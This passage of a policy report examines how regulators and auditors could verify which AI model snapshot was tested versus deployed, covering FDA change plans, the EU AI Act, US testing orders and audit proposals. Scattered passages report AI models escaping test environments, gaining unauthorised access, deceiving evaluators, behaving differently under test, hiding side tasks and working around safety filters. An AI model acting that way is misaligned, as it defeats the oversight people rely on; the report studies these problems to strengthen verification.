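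Now suppose the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can also predict instability before it begins. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate haven't changed. To advertise the new ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan didn't mention prediction and contains no method for testing it. A warning before instability begins might also lead doctors to treat patients differently, so the old results provide little evidence about whether it is safe.

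A change allowed by the plan can also fall outside it if the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan's protocol. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer would need a new submission even if the model had improved, because otherwise manufacturers could choose their tests after seeing the results.

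FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans for devices that update automatically, but suggests that these plans set clear limits on how far the updates can go. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. FDA's authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number, which identify exactly which version was approved. A manufacturer that departs from the plan risks seizure of its product or a court injunction.

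Other countries may adopt similar arrangements. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), gives regulators principles for writing their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should include, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### When the device maker doesn't control the model

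A change plan depends on the manufacturer knowing when the model is changing, and a company that builds a medical device on another company's large language model may not know. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) identifies updates to the underlying model as one way such devices may change over time. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that FDA's paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model separately from the device maker's own.

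If a hospital tool calls "deepseek-chat" over the internet and DeepSeek changes the model behind the name, the device maker can't run its protocol before the change takes effect. The maker could avoid this by running its own copy of an open-weight model, or by getting the supplier to commit by contract to keep serving one snapshot, though the promise would be harder to check.

FDA has mostly yet to face this problem. No medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, and to finalise its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life.

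### Approving each version or approving a process

An AI regulator could approve every version separately, as Nevada does with control programs. This is easy to enforce, but every retrained version would have to wait for an assessment.

Alternatively, a regulator could approve a process for changing versions. The developer would register a change plan with the first audited snapshot, then add the hash of each later snapshot and the results of the tests the plan required. A matching hash would show that a model was on the list, but the evidence that it belonged there would come from the developer's own tests. After Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a regulator would have good reason to repeat some of the developer's tests without warning. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

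The FDA's version works because a heart monitor has a narrow job and an agreed measure of how well it does it. A general-purpose AI model has neither, and each retraining might give it abilities that nobody listed in the plan. Process approval therefore seems better suited to small, well-defined changes, such as a quantised copy or extra training to reduce needless refusals, with each resulting model compared against the audited snapshot. A newly trained base model should probably go back for a full assessment.

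A change plan that tests for the wrong things could miss a problem, even in a small update. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks before releasing the GPT-4o update it later withdrew hadn't specifically measured how much the model flattered users. If a regulator had approved those checks as a change plan, the update could have passed.

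## What the EU AI Act requires providers to record about a model's identity

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), has separate rules for AI models and products. It treats some products much as regulators treat medical devices, but it has no approval step for the large models that many of them run on.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can competently do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Its provider, usually the developer, must document the model and show regulators the documents if they ask, but does not need permission to release it. A high-risk AI system is a product with a sensitive use, such as software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. Its provider needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling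 it. If a recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer follows the model rules and the tool's maker follows the high-risk rules.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the digital omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready.

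| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

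### What a general-purpose model's documents identify

The Act's main article on general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces as amended, requires each provider to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also prepare a shorter set of information for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems.

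Two annexes of the EU AI Act set out the minimum information that providers must document. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the technical documentation to cover the model's release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, along with its training. *Annex XII*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to give downstream providers many of the same facts, plus the versions of any relevant software used with the model. Neither annex requires a hash of the weights, or even a version number for the model itself.

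An update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o in April 2025 normally changes the weights but not the architecture, parameter count or original release date, so those entries would describe both versions equally well. The documentation must also include evaluation results, which might differ between the versions if the provider had tested both. But an official comparing the results would have only the provider's account of the model, and nothing to check a model file against.

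### The "Model authenticity" entry

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes slightly further than the annexes. Signing it is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories fill in the Code's *Model Documentation Form*, which has a "Model authenticity" entry. There they provide evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity "where available", such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" or, for a model that customers reach online, its web address.

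"Binaries" presumably means the model's files. If so, the form suggests a hash where it is least needed, because anyone can download the published weights and compute it. Few of these models need the form, since the Act exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from these documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The open-weight models that still need it are the most capable ones and those whose licences are too restrictive to qualify for the exemption.

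For a closed model, the form suggests an endpoint, the web address to which customers' software sends requests. The address can show that a service belongs to the company that claims to run it, but not which weights the service uses. The company can replace the weights without changing the address, just as DeepSeek has replaced the models behind the name "deepseek-chat".

A closed provider could easily supply a more informative entry, because it holds the files and can commit to them without revealing them. For each snapshot, it could list a commitment, the name customers use and the dates when it served the snapshot. The form asks only for the names of the publicly available versions and has no entry for system prompts, misuse filters or the recipe for a quantised copy. Annex XI requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe how the software components fit together, where applicable,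 but this description doesn't identify which version of a filter was running on a given day.

The words "where available" weaken the entry further. They could mean that a provider must supply any evidence it can reasonably produce, or only evidence it already has. On the second reading, a provider that has never hashed its weights can leave the entry blank.

The form designates the entry for the AI Office and national authorities but not for downstream providers, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on a model has no right under the form to see that model's hash. Even the authorities receive the entry only when the AI Office asks for it, and the AI Office may request only what is strictly necessary for the task at hand.

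So nobody outside the company has to hold a reference value for a model when it is released. A provider that gets a request six months later could hash whatever files it has by then. The form includes a date and a version number, and signatories to the Code are supposed to protect their documents from unauthorised changes, but the provider keeps the documents and decides which changes to authorise. The deterrent to cheating is the fine for giving the Commission misleading information. A commitment lodged with a third party at release would make cheating detectable.

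### When an update makes a new model

The Act sets no deadline for updating the documentation after a model changes. Signatories to the Code promise to update it to reflect material changes and to keep old versions for at least ten years after the model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An investigator could use the old versions to reconstruct a model's history in as much detail as the provider chose to record.

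How much history one set of documents covers depends on what counts as one model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose models, a model's life begins with the main pre-training run, in which it learns from a very large body of data, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. The flattering GPT-4o and the version OpenAI restored four days later would probably count as one model. Providers therefore don't have to start a new set of documents for every adjustment, but one "model" in EU law can be a long series of snapshots that behave quite differently.

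The guidelines have another test for a company that modifies somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close, and removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that. The FDA instead asks whether a change could affect safety, which is harder to judge but much closer to what an auditor cares about. A company that crosses the threshold and fills in the form has to name the original model and, if there were several versions, the one it used.

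### Model reports and outside evaluators

Article 55 of the Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which by default are those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the provider sends the AI Office a model report on the risks, tests and safeguards before release. The provider also describes the versions it is offering or about to offer, and how their risks and safeguards differ. This description is the closest these rules come to a list of snapshots, but it is in prose, so nobody could match it against a file.

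After release, the provider runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of further training. It must repeat the full assessment if its reasons for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into products has changed substantially. Because these conditions depend on risk, a change to the weights alone doesn't require a full reassessment. They also depend on the provider noticing the risk, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering might not be reassessed.

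The chapter also tells signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless they offer an equally safe model instead. Evaluators need those versions to find out what the model could do if somebody got past its refusals. The version they test may therefore differ deliberately from the one the public uses, and readers of their results need to know how the two are related. The provider can grant access through an API (an interface for sending requests over the internet), but evaluators then receive no files and have to take the provider's word for which version answered.

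### High-risk systems

The documentation for a high-risk system identifies the product much better. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it must give the system's version and how that relates to earlier versions. It must also list relevant software and firmware versions, describe the changes the provider has made over the system's life, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This resembles the register that carmakers keep for an RXSWIN, except that Annex IV doesn't mention hashes. A provider could tie the test results to particular files by including the tested version's hash in each signed report.

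Providers will also have to enter most systems with listed uses in an EU database, which is largely public. The entry includes the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that makes it traceable. A hash would qualify, but a provider could give a product number instead. The omnibus shortened the entries for systems that are used in sensitive areas but that their providers consider low-risk. Unlike some countries' registries, the database covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. For these models, the Act only requires the Commission to publish a list of those with systemic risk.

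Most providers of systems with listed uses will assess their own products. Among these systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the assessment procedure for that kind of product, which often involves a notified body too.

Annex VII of the Act lets a notified body examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking the system, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. It could therefore certify a system without seeing the weights. The certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system. A notified body that did get access could hash the weights and include the digest in the certificate, but the annex doesn't require it to. In Nevada,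 by contrast, a gambling laboratory must list a digest for each applicable file.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in the original documentation don't count. FDA's predetermined change control plans work similarly, but FDA reviews those plans, whereas a provider that assesses its own system under the Act also approves its own plan.

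*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants. The vendor replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it, so providers can reduce later reassessments by defining the original one broadly. Annex IV limits this somewhat because it requires a detailed description of planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant, so a statement that the model may be upgraded should not be enough.

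A hash check would fail in two of Schnurr's other cases. In one, a company's HR department uses the vendor's settings to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The risks may shift although no code or training data has changed. In the other, a hospital has one system that scores patients' risk before surgery and another that uses the scores to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it, within its approved plan, which slightly changes what the scores mean. The alarm system may now perform worse even though its own files have not changed.

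A company that builds on someone else's model can at least ask for warning of changes. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The Act doesn't specifically mention notice of a new model version, so the maker of the recruitment tool would have to negotiate for it.

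Identity will also matter under the high-risk rules because systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason to claim that a system's design hasn't changed significantly. If nobody recorded a hash before the rules started, a regulator who doubts this claim will have to reconstruct the old version from the provider's own records.

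### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and for any further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission could probably use this power to ask a closed provider for the hash of every snapshot the provider has served in the EU, as long as it explained why it needed the hashes.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left it unclear whether the Commission could see the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, made clear that access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure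 that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it is answering. The Commission can ask for access to everything the provider's employees can access. It can also appoint independent experts, and when it judges their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

These powers are broad enough to check the whole chain of custody. Inspectors could hash the stored weights, compare the digest with the provider's records and watch a server load the same files. They could then send the same questions to that server and, through an ordinary customer account, to the public service. The ordinary account matters because a provider that recognises the Commission's account could send its requests to a better-behaved model, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently when they detected a laboratory test.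 The Commission can make a provider switch off any logging that would track its access, which helps keep its test questions secret but doesn't prevent this rerouting.

The omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose maker also develops the underlying model, with some exceptions. These systems likely include ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the product and its model. The AI Office can enter the company's premises, copy data and order the company to retain whatever investigators may need, which could include old snapshots of the model. But it can only enter premises in the EU, and a company may keep its weights elsewhere.

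### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients.

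Some of the requests followed two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises press reports. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

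In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It may have known and preferred not to tell journalists. But a recall order has to specify what the company must withdraw, and the documentation rules don't guarantee that the AI Office has a list of model snapshots to work from.

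Regular checks would also require staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even rare checks could worry a large company.

Nothing in the Act, the omnibus, the implementing regulation or the Code requires the AI Office to compare a served model with a registered hash, or requires the provider of a closed model to register one. The AI Office may make this comparison if it decides to evaluate a model, but it would have to get the reference hash from the provider. The Commission could require better records without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It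 could require a hash for every snapshot, although under the current wording the provider would still keep the hashes itself until an authority asked for them.

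## Testing before release by governments and hired auditors

Governments and independent evaluators test some AI models shortly before launch, while the developer can still fix any problems they find. But the developer may change the model between the test and the release, so the results may describe a version the public never uses. Laboratories that test gambling software have less trouble with this because manufacturers submit finished programs and need approval for later changes.

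### What evaluators receive

Outside evaluators usually get API access to a near-final snapshot of the model. Some also get versions with fewer safeguards, but evaluators rarely get the weights.

A developer can remove safeguards by switching off the filters around a model, which leaves the weights and their hash unchanged. It can also supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. That version has different weights, so its hash won't match the released model's.

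A system card is a developer's own report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, covers two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, using the final snapshots unless the card notes otherwise. Outside evaluators tested various iterations, and each evaluator had versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

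A reader can therefore tell roughly which version each result applies to. But only people inside Anthropic can tell which weights "final snapshots" refers to, and the card is inconsistent about Mythos's safeguards. The summary says they are more permissive than Fable's, while the section on evaluations says Mythos has none. Perhaps Anthropic switched off the remaining safeguards for testing, but anyone trying to repeat the tests would need to know whether it did.

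A model's configuration can change its test results even when its weights stay the same. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version, which ordinary customers can't use, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

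Safeguards can also change after a developer has written about them. In the change log of its June card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic notes that some concerns about the model's welfare relate to a "prior version of these safeguards".

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, turned on internet access and turned off the provider's cybersecurity safeguards when it tested Mythos 5. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and all but two of them involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent used invented identities to try to get the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI noted that the setup didn't reflect commercial use. The results may not apply to the next version either, since in a later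 Anthropic simulation Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

In 2025, Apollo Research, a London evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later snapshot without asking Apollo for another formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, but the evidence that the released model behaved better came mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

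### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to be careful. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards, and details of training and security would help competitors and attackers. The tests themselves can also do harm. After AISI's results, Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that these concerns are manageable. Some of them work at Apollo or at METR, another evaluator. They accept that many details should stay confidential, but they see this as a reason for independent auditors, because the public can't check those details. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to attack their systems. An AI company could show its most sensitive material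 to a few auditors on its own premises, or have an AI system analyse the material and pass on a summary.

They also object to how developers currently grant access. Each evaluator usually works under its own contract, on terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

A developer can identify the snapshot while keeping its weights confidential, because a randomised commitment reveals practically nothing about them. A developer that offers only an API could give the evaluator a commitment before testing and publish one at launch. If the two differed, readers would know that the evaluator had tested another snapshot. The evaluator would still have to trust that the API was using the committed weights during testing.

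### Executive Order 14409

The US government's pre-release testing is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the government develops a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

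The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose the government tests a snapshot in March, partners receive it in April, and the developer retrains it before a public launch in June. The developer would have followed the order, but the public would be using weights that the government hadn't tested. The order doesn't define "access", and it doesn't require developers to record which version they supplied or to return to the government if they change it.

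The framework implementing the order might fill these gaps. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework's tests are voluntary and measure models' offensive hacking capabilities.

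The framework's text has remained secret. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it, and CBS News reported the next day that he hadn't. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework contains sensible rules about model versions.

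Secrecy also makes the government's decisions hard to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, though involving them would take extra time. They could keep a commitment to each snapshot they assessed, so that the developer or the NSA wouldn't hold the only record.

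### Who tests first

In Britain, AISI's access has depended on cooperation from American companies. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, early safeguards and internal security information. A year later it released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported later that month that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model.

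The White House asked for US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". In October the administration dropped its request that developers withhold models from AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times covered in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

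The order of testing can affect which model each government sees. If American testers find a weakness and the developer retrains the model to fix it, British testers who go second will receive different weights. If the two governments then disagree about the risk, they won't know whether the difference lies in their methods or in the model. They could check whether they tested the same model by comparing the commitments the developer gave them, without exchanging weights or classified results.

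Early access also matters for safety. Ticong points out that a review after launch can still find problems, but that AISI would miss the period when the developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. The most useful version to test may therefore be one the developer expects to replace.

### The September accord and the hired auditors

Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

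That is an odd standard for an audit, because Volkswagen's test-cheating software would have met it by working as its designers intended. It is also hard to apply without a written record of what the designers wanted from a particular version of a model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would presumably have failed, because OpenAI hadn't meant the model to flatter people so much, but an auditor who had tested the previous week's snapshot would have passed the model.

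In December the six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
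| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls for safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of its board to have met and reviewed compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. None of the five commitments covers which snapshots the auditors will examine or what happens to their conclusions when a model changes.

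The companies could settle both matters in their contracts with the auditors. A contract could require the company to commit to each snapshot before the auditor tests it, and to report later changes to the weights or safeguards. It could also let the auditor publish the commitment alongside the conclusion. Because the companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them, a contract should also make it hard for a company to drop an auditor who reports a mismatch. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between the companies and the auditors, and standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, and Nevada's fine against GLI suggests that such oversight is needed.

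### State laws in California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a hash, so a reader has to match the report to a model by name and release date.

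SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has changed substantially enough to need a new report. Each company therefore sets its own criteria, so whether an update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o needed a new report would depend partly on how OpenAI had defined a substantial change. The FDA also leaves the first decision to the manufacturer, but it supplies the questions the manufacturer must answer.

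SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits examine the developer rather than a particular model snapshot.

An annual audit can examine how a company tests its models and whether it keeps proper records, but it can't check every release in advance. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 about three months apart, so a yearly report could easily be several versions out of date. An auditor could make the report more useful by listing a commitment for each snapshot covered and noting which snapshots it had tested itself. The auditor could also check whether the company deployed the same snapshots that appeared in its safety reports.

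### Levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they rely on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
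| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Identity checks could become stricter at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor might accept the company's commitment to a set of weights and its assurance that the API used them. At AAL-2, with deeper access, the auditor could watch engineers hash the files and compare the result with deployment records. An AAL-4 audit would need much stronger evidence about which model answers users, because secretly serving a different one is a kind of deception that the audit has to rule out.

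Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would periodically assess slow-moving matters such as governance, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the API and its configuration continuously.

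Commitments would make some of these conditions easy to check by computer. An auditor could specify that a finding about refusals holds only while the weights and misuse filter match the registered versions. If the company replaced either one, the finding would lapse until somebody reviewed the change.

A register of released models would still be too narrow for Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to include the models a company uses internally. A model can help write code or run experiments inside the company long before its release. To cover such models, the company would have to register snapshots when it first uses them, rather than at launch.

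### What a matching hash would add

Suppose an evaluator has 30 days with a model. For the first three weeks, the developer could let the evaluator test successive snapshots while engineers fix the problems it finds. The developer would then freeze the weights and give the evaluator a commitment to the frozen snapshot. The evaluator would spend the remaining days repeating the most important tests on that snapshot. At launch, someone with access to the files would check that the deployed weights match it.

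A match would show that retraining had not made the final tests obsolete. The developer could also use it to show customers that an independent result applied to the product they were buying. This works only if the evaluator can confirm that the API was running the frozen weights during the tests, perhaps by watching engineers load them onto the server.

A customer comparing hashes still couldn't tell whether an evaluator had tested Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. The record would also have to identify the filters and system prompt, and note any safeguards the evaluator had asked the developer to turn off.

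A mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean the developer did something wrong. Apollo had advised against releasing the early version of Claude Opus 4, so a match between that version's hash and the released model's would have been alarming. But with a mismatch, readers would have known not to apply Apollo's results directly to the released model, and Apollo would have had a reason to ask for another test.

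An evaluator could test exactly the same weights and safeguards that are deployed and still get a misleading result, because a model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported that recent models often consider this possibility during evaluations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

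Evidence from ordinary use can help because the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, too rarely for a short evaluation to find reliably. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as parts of the same task. A registered hash would help investigators link the three. If a model misbehaved in use, they could tell whether evaluators had tested the same weights and missed the problem, or whether a later change might have caused it.

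## Whether outsiders can link published evaluations to served models

An evaluator who works with a developer can at least ask which snapshot the developer supplied. Customers, journalists and most researchers have only the company's published reports and what its API returns. Three studies from 2026 show that outsiders can establish little from these sources.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard to measure what companies disclose about changes after release. They asked 29 questions about each of nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The questions cover, for example, whether customers can choose a version that won't change and how much notice they get before a model is withdrawn. They asked a separate set of four questions about each of seven hosting companies, which run models from several developers.

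The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives model versions their own identifiers in the API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| Describes behaviour changes to existing models in its changelog | 3 |
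| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the API serves the evaluated model | 0 |

An alias is a general product name, such as "gpt-5" or DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", which went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Abraham and Bucknall then took each provider's latest safety evaluation and tried to trace it to the model on sale. They counted a chain of custody as established only if the evaluation met three conditions:

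1. It names a unique identifier for the tested model.
2. Customers can still reach that identifier through the API.
3. It describes the methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

They found no complete chain at any provider. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for variants called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't specify whether any of the scores came from gpt-5-2025-08-07, the snapshot offered through the API. The card therefore fails the first condition. OpenAI plans to shut down the snapshot on 11 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to test it through the standard API.

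Anthropic came closest to making this link possible. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID never change, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released snapshot. An outsider who believes both statements can connect most of the card's results to the model served through the API. The exceptions are some dangerous-capability scores, for which Anthropic reported the highest result from several internal snapshots.

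Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic no credit for a verifiable link, because an outsider can't check either statement. That standard is strict, since the question on their scorecard is only whether someone can map the served model to an evaluation using public information. A more lenient rater might have given Anthropic the point.

One person did all the scoring, from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers again, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. A company with a low score may still keep good records. It could hash every snapshot it serves and get no credit because it didn't publish the hashes.

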